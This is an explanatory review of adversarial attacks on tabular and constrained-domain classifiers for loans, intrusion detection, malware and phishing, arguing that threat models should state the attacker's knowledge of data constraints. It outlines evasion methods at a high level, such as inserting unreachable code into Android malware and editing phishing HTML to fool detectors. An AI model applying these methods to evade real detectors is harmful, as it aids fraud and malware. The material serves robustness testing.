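# Feasible Adversarial Examples and What a Black-Box Attacker Is Assumed to Know About the Data

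## Adversarial examples, data constraints and kinds of attacker

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. The first known cases involved spam filters, but attacks on image classifiers made the subject famous. Pixel changes that no person would notice can make a classifier assign the wrong label, and so can black and white stickers on a road sign, according to the taxonomy of machine-learning attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

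Models that score loan applications, flag fraudulent payments or screen network traffic and program files are open to the same kind of attack. But loan records, network flows and programs have to obey rules that limit what an attacker can change, while images have hardly any such limits. If an altered input breaks these rules, it cannot exist in the real world, or the receiving system rejects it before the model runs. An altered input that follows them is *feasible*, and only feasible inputs threaten a working system.

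The usual definition of an adversarial example does not require the altered input to obey the rules of its domain. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, gives this definition. For a classifier f and an input x whose true label is y, an altered input x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The second condition limits the size of the change, which researchers measure as the largest change to any single value, the straight-line distance between the two inputs, or the number of values that differ. Data with rules requires a third condition, that x′ satisfies every *data constraint*, meaning every condition that all genuine inputs in the domain satisfy.

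### Why images are the easy case

A pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and an attacker can set each one independently. Almost any grid of such numbers is a valid image file, though not always a sensible picture. If an attack pushes a value outside this range, clipping it to the nearest limit makes it valid again, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) notes that images need no other correction. The size limit ε is then needed only to keep the picture looking the same to a person.

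Programs are at the other extreme. Changing a single byte of a Windows executable can break it, according to *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), although a few places are safe to change, such as debugging information or extra bytes at the end of the file. A change may also leave a program that runs but does something else. In an example from *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a call that writes a file becomes one that reads it, which is no use to the attacker.

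Even a small numerical change can turn a network record into one that could not exist. TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data, and only TCP uses the control markers known as TCP flags, so a record of a UDP flow with TCP flags set is impossible. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) tested leading attacks on intrusion-detection and phishing data and found that up to 82% of the resulting examples broke constraints of this sort. An algorithm learned the constraints from data, so the figure depends in part on how well it learned them.

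In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) wrote out by hand the rules that a feasible record must satisfy. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes the input step by step to raise the model's error. It caused misclassification every time against a neural network that detects botnet traffic, and for 22.2% of applications against one that scores loans. None of the altered records in either set was feasible.

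The size of a change is also less informative in tabular data because even a small change can alter the correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field and leaves the record valid, but the record now describes a different applicant, whom the lender may be right to refuse. Feasibility is necessary for a meaningful attack on such data, but it does not guarantee that the model's new answer is a mistake.

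### Format, relations and fields out of reach

Data constraints come in two kinds. A *format constraint* restricts the type, range or permitted categories of a single field or its encoding. A *relation constraint* restricts how the values of several fields relate to each other.

Many format errors arise from how categories are encoded. One-hot coding represents a category as a set of columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can produce impossible values. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of robustness tests for financial models, gives the example of a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) applied HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, to a classifier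 of network traffic. The attack put values as high as 247,739 in the one-hot columns for connection state. It changed the model's prediction for 81.8% of the 1,000 records, most of which no longer made sense.

Silva and colleagues then forced each altered record back into the legal format after the attack, and the share fell to 42.9%. The format itself does not provide that much protection, because an attack designed for tables changed the prediction for 89.2% of the records while keeping the changes plausible. That attack needs information about how the data are distributed.

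Violations of relation constraints are harder to spot because each field looks fine by itself. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a phishing page. A value of 0.5 in a yes-or-no field is a format error. A page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites breaks a relation, because each percentage is legal but no real page can have both. Other relations follow from arithmetic or logic. A host name cannot be longer than the web address that contains it, and a borrower cannot have more open credit accounts than total accounts.

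The number of rules varies widely between datasets. For their version of the Lending Club data, a set of US loan records that researchers often use, Simonetto and colleagues wrote 94 range limits (a lower and an upper one for each of 47 fields) and 10 relations. For the botnet data, they wrote 360 relations. The range limits are the lowest and highest values in the training data, so a genuine application for a slightly larger loan than any in that data would count as infeasible. A written list of constraints only estimates the real ones, and it can be too strict as well as too loose.

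Fields that the attacker cannot change are a separate matter, although many authors, including Dyrmishi and colleagues, list them as another type of constraint. A borrower can choose the loan amount and term, and can misstate their income, but cannot edit the file at the credit bureau. A record with a better credit history is possible, but this borrower has no way to produce it. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, make the same distinction between a constrained domain, which limits what inputs can exist, and a constrained adversary, who can reach only some of them. In network traffic, for example, the attacker cannot control a packet's round-trip time.

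The two limits can have very different effects on the same test. On a set of online payments, Zeng and colleagues first ran an attack that ignored the rules, and it produced no feasible successes. Restoring valid one-hot coding at every step raised the average to 93.7. Freezing the fields that a fraudster could not change then cut it to 4.3, because the model relied heavily on those fields. Some studies still leave out both limits. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, lets the attacker alter every field and defers types, ranges and relations to future work.

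### A worked example: the loan instalment

Lending Club's records contain a relation that anyone can check with a calculator. The monthly instalment I follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of monthly payments T:

I = L·R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077, or about 332.14, where 1.43077 is the approximate value of (1.01)^36. Over 60 months, (1.01)^60 is about 1.81670, and the instalment has to be about 222.44.

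Suppose a model rejects the 36-month application, and an attack finds that it would accept the same record with the term changed to 60. The altered record has an amount of 10,000, a rate of 1%, a term of 60 months and an instalment of 332.14. It passes every format check because the term and the instalment are each ordinary values. But no loan has this combination of values, because payments of 332.14 a month would clear the debt after 36 months.

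The two obvious repairs are to lower the instalment to 222.44, or to keep it and raise the amount to roughly 14,930. Either repair changes a second field by a lot, so the feasible record is further from the original than the impossible one. An attacker who looks for the smallest change without knowing the formula will therefore tend to settle on an impossible record.

The repaired record may not work either. The model may take the instalment into account and reject the application again at 222.44. Simonetto and colleagues had this problem when they passed the output of the standard attack to a solver, a program that searches for nearby values satisfying all the rules. None of the resulting records was both feasible and misclassified. An attack that applied the rules throughout its search succeeded on 97.48% of the same loan applications.

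### Feature space and problem space

So far the discussion has treated a loan as a row of numbers, or vector, which the model receives as input. The set of all such vectors is the *feature space*. The *problem space* contains the real objects that the vectors represent, such as application forms, web pages, packets and program files. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the link between the two spaces as a function φ that turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z).

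The function usually cannot be reversed. Software can list a program's features, but if an attacker alters that list, there may be no program with exactly those features, or no practical way to build one. To add one feature to an Android app, an attacker may have to insert a call to a system function. The call needs valid parameters and supporting code, which add features the attacker did not want. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features*. They can help or hurt the attack, and the attacker generally cannot predict which.

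The loan also has a side effect. If the lender's software computes the instalment, an applicant who asks for 60 months gets a record with an instalment of 222.44, even without having seen the formula. An attacker who alters real objects obeys many of the rules without knowing them, whereas one who alters vectors has to know the rules or find them out.

Testers still often work in feature space because the same attack can be used in different domains once someone has listed each domain's constraints. An attack on real objects needs a separate set of safe changes for each domain, and the changes that work on Android apps don't help with loan forms. However, a successful attack in feature space is a weaker result. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that such an attack, under the constraints that hold there, is necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack on the real object. This is because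 some requirements, such as that a program still works, may not be represented in the feature vector.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Most authors describe the attacker's knowledge with one of three labels, all of which refer to knowledge of the model under attack. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore calculate which change to the input will shift the output most. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume they do to see the worst case.

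A *black-box* attacker does not know the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can send inputs to the model and read the answers; others cannot.

*Grey-box* covers everything between white-box and black-box, so its meaning depends on how each paper defines it. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data. Simonetto and colleagues use the term for an attack that needs only the model's probability for each input and the list of constraints. Zeng and colleagues use "black-box" for attacks that also rely only on the model's outputs.

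Black-box attacks usually take one of three routes:

- **Queries that return scores.** The model answers with a confidence, say a 37% probability of default. The attacker makes a small change, sees whether the number rises or falls, and uses many such trials to estimate the direction that a white-box attacker would simply calculate.
- **Queries that return only labels.** The answer is "approve" or "reject" and nothing more. A typical attack starts from an input that already gets the answer it wants, then moves towards the original while staying on the right side of the line. HopSkipJump works in this way. The cost in queries can be high: *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) speaks of up to tens of thousands of closely similar ones, whereas NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.
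- **Transfer from a surrogate model.** The attacker trains a substitute for the target, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of it, and submits the result to the real model in the hope that it fails in the same way.

Transfer is the only one of the three open to an attacker who cannot query at all. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author with no access to the victim's detector. Transfer can work well on data that must follow rules. In 2020 experiments by Sheatsley and colleagues, up to 93% of the examples from one attack and 100% of those from another transferred to different models trained on similar network data.

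Each route also requires the attacker to know something about the data, though the labels don't show this. Training a surrogate takes data that closely resemble the target's training data. *Back in Black* (2021) lists needing no knowledge of the dataset as an advantage of score-based query attacks. That is fair for images, but a lender's system may reject a malformed record without returning a score for the attacker to learn from.

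Zeng and colleagues show how much the constraints matter when access to the model stays the same. They compared three attackers on Lending Club's records, all of them white-box. When the attack ignored the constraints, an average of 3.7 of the records that changed the model's prediction were feasible. That number rose to 2,071 when the attack recalculated the instalment from the formula after each step, and to 2,832.3 when it also left alone the fields that a borrower cannot change.

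It is even less clear what a black-box attacker should be assumed to know. The instalment formula is in any finance textbook, but the order and coding of the columns in a lender's database are not. Someone with no access to the model might know the formula, the coding, both or neither, and the term "black-box" does not specify which of these a tester should assume.

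## Stating knowledge of the data separately from knowledge of the model

A threat model for a loan classifier needs to state separately what the attacker knows about the model and what they know about the rules that loan records obey. *Constraint knowledge* means the attacker's knowledge of those rules.

Security researchers have published several checklists that describe attackers in more detail than "white-box" and "black-box" do. Three of them cover some knowledge of the data, but none has an entry for constraint knowledge, so a tester can fill in every line without stating whether the attacker knows the constraints.

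### Training data, features, algorithm and parameters

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data and X the set of features. The letter f stands for the learning algorithm, including the function it minimises during training, and w for the resulting parameters. A hat marks limited knowledge, so D̂ may be a substitute dataset that the attacker has collected from a similar source. In this notation the usual labels become:

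| Attacker | Knowledge |
|---|---|
| White-box | (D, X, f, w) |
| Grey-box, knows the type of algorithm | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) |
| Grey-box, does not know the type of algorithm | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| Black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) |

Biggio and Roli give even the black-box attacker an X̂, because they doubt that anyone can attack a system without some idea of its features. Their example is a malware detector that monitors programs as they run. Inserting code that never executes won't change anything the detector measures, so the attacker needs to know at least what kind of features it uses. They write that such knowledge may be "partial, but not completely absent".

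How much an attacker who knows X also knows about the constraints depends on how one reads X. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) has an earlier version of the list, which defines this item as the way real objects, such as emails or packets, become feature vectors. This is the function φ from the previous section. An attacker who knows φ completely can work out the format constraints, because φ determines which columns exist and what they can contain. They can also work out any relation that φ creates, such as an instalment that the lender's software calculates. An attacker who has only the column names can't confidently work out either the format constraints or these relations.

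The ambiguity matters because researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the feature representation. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), this is typically assumed even of attackers with limited knowledge. A reader cannot tell from this whether these attackers also know that a UDP record has no TCP flags.

Biggio and Roli place constraints under the attacker's capability. Malware has to remain malicious after the attacker alters it, for example, so the attacker can only choose from a space of possible modifications, Φ, and the best attack is the best one inside Φ. This implicitly assumes that every attacker, including the black-box attacker, has full knowledge of the limits, since nobody can confine a search to Φ without knowing them.

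### The FAIL scheme

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, noticed that researchers were using the label "black-box" for very different attackers. In Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), the attacker knows the full feature representation. In Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), the attacker has only the raw data from which the system extracts its features.

Real systems don't fit the labels well either. A commercial malware detector may have a publicly known architecture but private training data. Some of its features, such as system calls, are public knowledge, while others, such as reputation scores, are secret. Suciu and colleagues therefore describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

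- Features: which features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the target's.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Separating features from leverage is useful for loan data, because a borrower may know that the lender looks at credit history but cannot edit it. Suciu and colleagues also list questions for each dimension. For leverage, they ask what side effects a change has. For example, an attacker who posts tweets to alter word frequencies also increases the number of tweets.

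This question comes closer to relation constraints than anything else in the three checklists, but it is about what the side effects are, which the attacker may not know. Instances are also relevant because an attacker with enough genuine records can infer some of the rules, though having records is different from having the rules. The FAIL scheme does use the word "constraints", but to mean the attacker's success criteria, the defences they must avoid and their budget, such as a maximum number of queries.

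For each published attack, Suciu and colleagues ask whether the paper states the attacker's limits on a given dimension and whether it tests the attack under those limits. If the paper states no limits, the attack rests on an implicit assumption. Several well-known image attacks rest on such an assumption about features, because they require the attacker to read every pixel but the papers never say so. This omission does little harm with images, since everyone knows what a pixel is, but it matters more with a lender's database, whose columns an attacker may not know. The same two questions apply equally well to knowledge of constraints.

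### Five powers over an intrusion detector

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list five things over which an attacker may have power:

| Power | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Training data | Read access, write access or none |
| Feature set | Full, partial or no knowledge |
| Detection model | Full, partial or no knowledge |
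| Oracle (feedback from the detector) | Unlimited, limited or none |
| Manipulation depth | Changes to real traffic or to feature vectors |

Training data and features are treated separately because access to one does not guarantee knowledge of the other. An organisation may store its training data as raw packets and compute the features only when the detector runs. An intruder who copies the packets would still have to guess part of the feature set.

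Apruzzese and colleagues leave constraints out of the five powers but include them in their advice to testers. If an attack changes feature vectors, the tester should check that dependencies between features still hold and that no value is impossible, such as a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes. In their survey of existing attacks, they also record whether the researchers made sure that the altered traffic kept its integrity and remained malicious. These records do not show whether the attacker knew the constraints in advance.

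Manipulation depth affects how much this gap matters, because an attacker who changes real traffic needs to know less about the data's constraints than one who writes feature vectors.

Adding a fifth element to Biggio and Roli's tuple would close the gap. The tuple would become θ = (D, X, f, w, C), where C stands for the data constraints and Ĉ for partial or mistaken knowledge of them. Simonetto and colleagues already come close to this, since they list the constraints as a separate item in what their attacker knows, alongside the model, its parameters and the features.

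### Three constraint sets and two errors

A test of feasible attacks involves three sets of constraints, which can all differ: the constraints that really hold, those the attacker believes in, and those the evaluator checks. It is easiest to compare them through the inputs they accept:

- T contains the inputs that satisfy the true constraints.
- B contains the inputs that the attacker believes to be feasible.
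- E contains the inputs that pass the evaluator's check.

Adding a rule to a constraint set can only reduce the number of inputs it accepts. A constraint set is *sound* if every input it accepts is a genuine possible input, and *complete* if it accepts every genuine possible input. The evaluator's check is sound if E lies inside T, and complete if T lies inside E.

Let M be the set of inputs that the model misclassifies, and suppose an attack returns one altered input x′ for each original. The evaluator reports the share of x′ that fall in both M and E. The share that would work in reality is the one that falls in both M and T. The difference between them is:

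reported − real = share of x′ in M and E but not T − share of x′ in M and T but not E

If the evaluator leaves out a true constraint and gets everything else right, E contains all of T plus some impossible inputs. The last term is then zero, so the reported rate cannot be too low, but it overstates the model's vulnerability whenever the attack returns one of the impossible inputs. An invented or over-strict rule understates the vulnerability because it rejects attacks that would have worked.

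A perfect check, with E equal to T, does not prevent mistakes about the attacker. Suppose the tester withholds a rule that a real attacker would know. B is then larger than T, and the simulated attacker may settle on an impossible input even though a feasible one was available. The check correctly rejects that input, and the tester records a failure. The real attacker would have searched inside T and might have succeeded. **Withholding constraints that a real attacker would know understates the model's vulnerability.**

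The loan of 10,000 at 1% a month shows both errors. Suppose the right decision is to reject the applicant, but the model approves any 60-month version of the loan, whatever the instalment. The correct instalment is 332.14 over 36 months and 222.44 over 60. Three attackers look for the smallest change that gets the loan approved:

| What the attacker believes | Record submitted | Result if the check includes the formula | Result if the check omits it |
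|---|---|---|---|
| The instalment formula holds | 60 months, 222.44 | Success | Success |
| No formula links the fields | 60 months, 332.14 | Failure | Success |
| The formula holds, and the lender offers only 36-month loans | None | Failure | Failure |

An attacker who doesn't know the instalment formula submits an impossible record, which counts as a success only if the evaluator doesn't check records against the formula. If the evaluator does check, the attack fails and the model looks safe, although anyone who can calculate an instalment could fool it.

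Believing a false constraint can damage an attack as much as not knowing a true one. The attacker who rules out 60-month loans submits only feasible examples, because their B lies inside T, but they never look where the model is weak. With an equally thorough search, they can succeed only where an attacker with the correct constraints would also succeed. An attacker can form such a false belief from a small sample that happens to contain only 36-month loans.

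Simonetto and colleagues attacked a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that detects malicious Windows programs. An earlier attack that ignores the data's constraints changed the model's answer for 51.99% of the malicious examples, but none of its output was feasible within the permitted size of change. Their own search, which uses the constraints, produced feasible misclassified records for 39.30%. A tester who ran only the earlier attack would have reported a success rate of either 52% or zero, depending on whether they checked feasibility, and both figures are wrong for an attacker who knows the constraints. The two attacks also search in different ways, so constraint knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

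Leaving the constraints out of both the attack and the check can underestimate how often feasible attacks succeed. The result would be an upper limit if the attack never missed an adversarial example, since every feasible success is also a success without the constraints, but real attacks do miss some. On a model that detects phishing addresses, the attack without constraints had a raw success rate of 11.25%, counting infeasible records, while the search with constraints reached 31.89%, counting only feasible ones.

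If the attacker and the check use the same list of constraints, B and E are identical, and anything the attack fits to the list will pass, even if the list is wrong. Ben-Tov and colleagues define feasible success by the same learned constraints that their attack, CaFA, tries to satisfy, so they needed other evidence that the constraints were good. They measured soundness and completeness separately, and also tried to turn altered feature vectors into real phishing pages.

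### A grid of the two kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the constraints can vary independently. The grid below imagines attackers on a loan-scoring service that accepts records as rows of numbers:

| | Knows all the constraints | Knows some of them | Knows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the model's internals | A developer of the service | Someone with a stolen model file and a sample of loan records | Someone with only the stolen model file |
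| Can query the model | A client with complete documentation of the fields and formulas | A client with a list of fields but no formulas | Someone who has found an undocumented interface |
| Cannot query the model | A former database engineer who never saw the model | Someone with public records from a similar lender | A stranger with no records |

The usual labels identify only the row. A white-box attacker can be anywhere in the top row, and a black-box attacker anywhere in the other two. A black-box attacker can also know more about the data than a white-box attacker. The client with complete documentation knows much more about valid records than the thief who has only a model file.

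In practice, almost no attacker belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. A stranger to the model who also has no records cannot train a useful surrogate and would not know what to submit. Biggio and Roli make much the same point about "zero knowledge".

To measure how much constraint knowledge helps an attacker, a tester should compare attackers in the same row and keep everything else fixed. The three white-box attackers of Zeng and colleagues in the previous section are an example from the top row. Silva and colleagues did something similar in the middle row, running two label-only attacks with and without the format repair described earlier. The repair added little to the running time, so saving time is a weak reason to omit it.

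### What published attacks state

Researchers handle the assumption quite differently in four attacks on tabular data. One of them, *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025), looks for a single change that works on many inputs at once. In another, *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker sees only the predicted label.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Format constraints | Relation constraints |
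|---|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues | Model and parameters | Known | Known |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues (CaFA) | White-box, architecture known | Known | Learned from a sample dataset |
| Nishad and colleagues | Architecture, parameters and loss function | Known | Known |
| Kazoom and colleagues | Predicted labels only | Enforced, source unstated | Enforced as "business rules", source unstated |

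Simonetto and colleagues make the clearest statement of what the attacker knows, and add that the attacker can submit only inputs that satisfy the constraints. The same list therefore serves as the true constraints, the attacker's beliefs about them, and the check on submitted inputs. This is a consistent worst case if the list is correct. Of their two attacks, the search-based one needs less than the threat model gives the attacker, because it uses the model's scores but not its parameters. It helps to state both what an attack requires and what the attacker is assumed to have.

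Nishad and colleagues give their attacker everything too, including example inputs. They also offer a way to learn constraints from data when nobody has written them down. The attacker then knows the learned constraints, which may not be the true ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues split the assumption about knowledge of the data in two. Their attacker knows the format constraints, which the model's developers defined when they designed the features, but has to learn the relations from data. They describe their assumptions as those of a worst-case attacker. This fairly describes the attacker's access to the model, but an attacker who knew the true relations could do better than one who has to infer them from a sample.

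Kazoom and colleagues assume the most restricted access to the model and say the least about what the attacker knows about the constraints. Their attack moves every altered record back into a valid set, which enforces ranges, whole numbers and business rules. They do not explain how an attacker who sees only labels would know these rules. The targeted version also uses a set of examples with the target label, which they suggest taking from the training data. They report success rates above 95% on a credit-card approval dataset for every model they tried. They did not test an attacker who had to guess the rules, so it is unknown how far those rates would fall.

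Such gaps are easy to overlook. In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues classify attacks only by knowledge of the model, counting 32 as black-box, 23 as white-box and 6 as grey-box. Separately, they find that 44 of the 53 papers address feasibility in some way and 28 deal with relations between fields.

In 14 papers the authors wrote the relations by hand, using their knowledge of the domain, and in five an algorithm extracted them from data. A tester who builds these relations into an attack also gives the attacker their source, which is either the tester's own expertise or the dataset.

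*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* leaves out constraint knowledge. It does list the missing constraints among its limitations and warn that the largest changes may be unrealistic for some network features, so readers at least know what kind of error to expect.

Writing the assumption down takes only a few sentences. For the loan-scoring service, a complete version might read:

> The attacker can send records to the service and sees only "approve" or "reject". They know the instalment formula, and they know the type and permitted values of every field from the service's documentation. They do not know the lender's limits on loan size, so they estimate them from 1,000 public loan records. An attack succeeds only if the record also passes a list of rules that the lender's engineers wrote independently of the attack.

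The first sentence covers access to the model, and the next two cover the attacker's beliefs and where they came from. The last describes the evaluator's check, which does not depend on the attacker's estimate of the size limits, so the test can reveal errors in that estimate.

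## Judging whether an attacker can be assumed to know the data format

A phishing detector works with two data formats. The web page has to follow the rules of HTML, which anyone can look up. The detector then converts the page into a row of numbers with its own columns, encoding and relations between fields. Someone who builds phishing pages knows HTML well but may never have seen such a row. A threat model that assumes the attacker knows "the data format" therefore has to specify which one.

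Pierazzi and colleagues use Γ for the constraints on real objects and Ω for the constraints on feature vectors. An attacker who knows Γ but not φ, the function that maps objects to feature vectors, can build valid objects but cannot list the constraints that their vectors obey.

### Five questions to ask about each constraint

Some constraints in a dataset are much easier to know than others, so it is best to take them one at a time and ask:

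1. Is the constraint public? File standards, network protocols, application forms and API schemas (descriptions of the data that a service accepts from other programs) are open to attackers too. Assume they know what these documents contain.
2. Does the attacker need a valid object anyway? Malware has to run and a phishing page has to load, or the attack achieves nothing. Assume the attacker knows the rules involved or has software that follows them.
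3. Who computes the derived fields? If the receiving system does, the values will be consistent even if the attacker has never heard of the rule. A test on feature vectors should then recalculate these fields after every change.
4. Does the owner keep the features or their encoding private? If so, don't grant the attacker constraints on them without naming a source, such as a former employee.
5. Can the attacker get sample data? If so, they can estimate constraints that nobody has published. Give the simulated attacker that estimate, errors included, instead of the true rule.

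Take an online loan application in which the borrower enters an amount, a term, a purpose and an income, and the lender's software adds everything else:

| Constraint | Where it comes from | What to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The term is 36 or 60 months | The form offers no other choice | The attacker knows it |
| The instalment matches the amount, rate and term | The lender's software calculates the instalment | It holds whatever the attacker knows |
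| Exactly one of the columns for loan purpose contains a 1 | The lender's software encodes the answer | It holds whatever the attacker knows |
| Open credit accounts do not exceed total accounts | The credit bureau supplies both numbers | It holds, and the attacker can change neither number |
| The amount stays below an unpublished multiple of income | The lender's software rejects larger requests before scoring them | The attacker does not know it but may estimate it from past loans |

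The borrower's knowledge matters only for the unpublished limit, because the form, the software and the credit bureau handle everything else.

A broker who sends complete records to the same lender through an API fills in the instalment and the purpose code, and a mistake in either may get the record rejected. But brokers could not use the service unless the lender documented those fields, so this attacker probably knows the rules.

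### When the receiving system computes the derived fields

Ben-Tov and colleagues describe a phishing page whose link percentages contradict each other. Such a page can exist only as a feature vector. An attacker who edits the page itself cannot produce the contradiction, because the detector calculates both percentages from the page's links.

*Raze to the ground* (2023) presents an attack that edits a phishing page's HTML to evade detectors. A search algorithm uses the detector's outputs to choose which edits to apply from a set of small changes that preserve the page's appearance and behaviour. Thirty queries were enough to ruin the performance of leading detectors. The attacker needs to know HTML well but doesn't need a list of relations between features.

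An attacker who does not know those relations is still at a disadvantage, because they cannot predict what the detector will calculate from a change. Attackers who can query the detector can find out by trying, but the others have to reproduce the calculation themselves to train a surrogate model on the same kind of features. Knowledge of the derived fields is therefore most useful to attackers with the least access to the model.

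Monitoring software computes many of the fields in network data. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of five public datasets by who controls them. In NSL-KDD, one of the five, the sender directly sets 20 of the 41 features, such as the number of bytes sent. Another nine are statistics that the sender can only influence, such as connection rates. The remaining 12 depend on the other computer, the network or the monitoring software.

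Li's attack changes only the features that the sender sets directly and freezes the rest. This is a sensible limit on what the attacker can reach, but it mishandles fields derived from others. In the UNSW-NB15 data, for example, the sender controls the number of bytes, while the sending rate is frozen. If the bytes double and the duration and rate stay the same, the record is inconsistent, because the monitor would have recalculated the rate for real traffic. Li reports a violation rate of zero, but this confirms only that the frozen fields did not change. Li also acknowledges that the attack does not enforce relations between features.

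An attacker would have to control the software that extracts the features to set a derived field directly. Apruzzese and colleagues' 2021 study of intrusion detectors put attacks that depend on this control among the least realistic. Setting features directly is more plausible where a model receives sensor readings over an industrial network, because an intruder there may be able to replace them.

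Other systems accept derived fields from outside. The tester then needs to find out whether the system checks those fields, because a written rule doesn't guarantee that it does. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) compares network software with the RFCs, the public documents that define internet protocols. One routing program accepted a message with a router identifier of zero, which the standard forbids, and its developers later confirmed and fixed the bug. A tester who relied on the standard would have called that message infeasible even though the program accepted it. Where possible, testers should submit a few malformed records to the real system to see whether it rejects them.

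### Five domains

The same questions give quite different answers in different domains:

| Domain | Assume the attacker knows | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Image files with 8-bit pixels | Pixel range, whole-number values, file format | Resizing, compression or filtering before the model |
| Network traffic | Protocol rules | The exact features, and the settings of the monitoring software |
| Executable and Android malware | File format, what keeps the program working | Which features the detector extracts, what it strips out first |
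| Credit applications | Choices on the form, loan arithmetic | Coding of the columns, internal limits, definitions of ratios |
| Commercial detectors with undisclosed features | Format of the files, pages or traffic they scan | Every constraint on the features |

The software that saves an image file enforces the pixel rules, so even a careless attacker will satisfy them. The attacker is less certain to know how the system processes the file before it reaches the model. Many systems shrink or compress images first, and a filter may remove the small changes the attack depends on. An attacker who knows how the system resizes images can exploit that step. This knowledge affects whether the attack works, but the file is feasible either way.

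Network protocols are public, and an intruder's computer already has software that produces valid packets. An attacker is less certain to know which features the detector uses. Apruzzese and colleagues think an expert could guess some of them, because all network detectors analyse either packets or summaries of connections, and their feature sets overlap. They consider the complete set hard to obtain, but think an attacker is unlikely to have no idea of it.

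Local settings are harder to guess. Some programs that summarise traffic have a fixed maximum duration for a connection, so no genuine record exceeds it, even if an attacker sent the traffic. An attacker who writes feature vectors instead could exceed the limit without realising.

Malware writers can run an altered program to see whether it still works. Pierazzi and colleagues' Android attack also shows that they have little need for a written list of rules. The attack takes a piece of code from a harmless app, along with the statements that code needs to run, and inserts it into a malicious app. A condition that is always false stops the new code from executing, so the app behaves as before. Altering each app took a few minutes on average. The attacker needs harmless apps, which are easy to get, and software that can extract code from them cleanly.

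In that experiment, the attacker also knew the detector's features and parameters. An attacker facing an unfamiliar detector would not be certain of either, and would not know what the detector discards before it analyses the features. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for adding unused permissions to an app, because a simple check could find and remove them.

A borrower applying for credit can read the form and find the instalment formula, but would find it much harder to learn how the lender codes its columns and where it sets its limits. Even researchers who have the data don't always use the same rules. Simonetto and colleagues wrote 10 relations for their version of the Lending Club records, whereas *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses a version with six. The two versions may have different columns, but a borrower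 who has seen neither could hardly be expected to know a complete list of rules. Public loan records would help, though one lender's limits may not apply at another.

**Commercial detectors.** A vendor may keep how a commercial detector works secret even from its customers. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker could buy the same product and test it without limit. The attacker would have to find out which product the target uses, pay for it and recreate the target's network, and even then the features it uses might stay hidden. Apruzzese and colleagues think only skilled and highly motivated attackers would go that far.

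A test of such a detector should therefore start from real files, pages or traffic. If the tester has to use feature vectors, any constraints on them come from the tester's own access to the product, which the attacker may not have.

However, secret features do not always protect a detector for long, because what attackers learn about it can remain useful after its owner redesigns it. Miao et al. (2023) tested the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, where a page has to get past two classifiers. A technique that researchers had developed against an older version still defeated one of them.

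### What real attackers seem to know

There is little evidence on real attackers, and most of it concerns what they know about models. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or in which the attacker had calculated gradients, which show how small changes to a model's input affect its output.

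The researchers then examined data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades.

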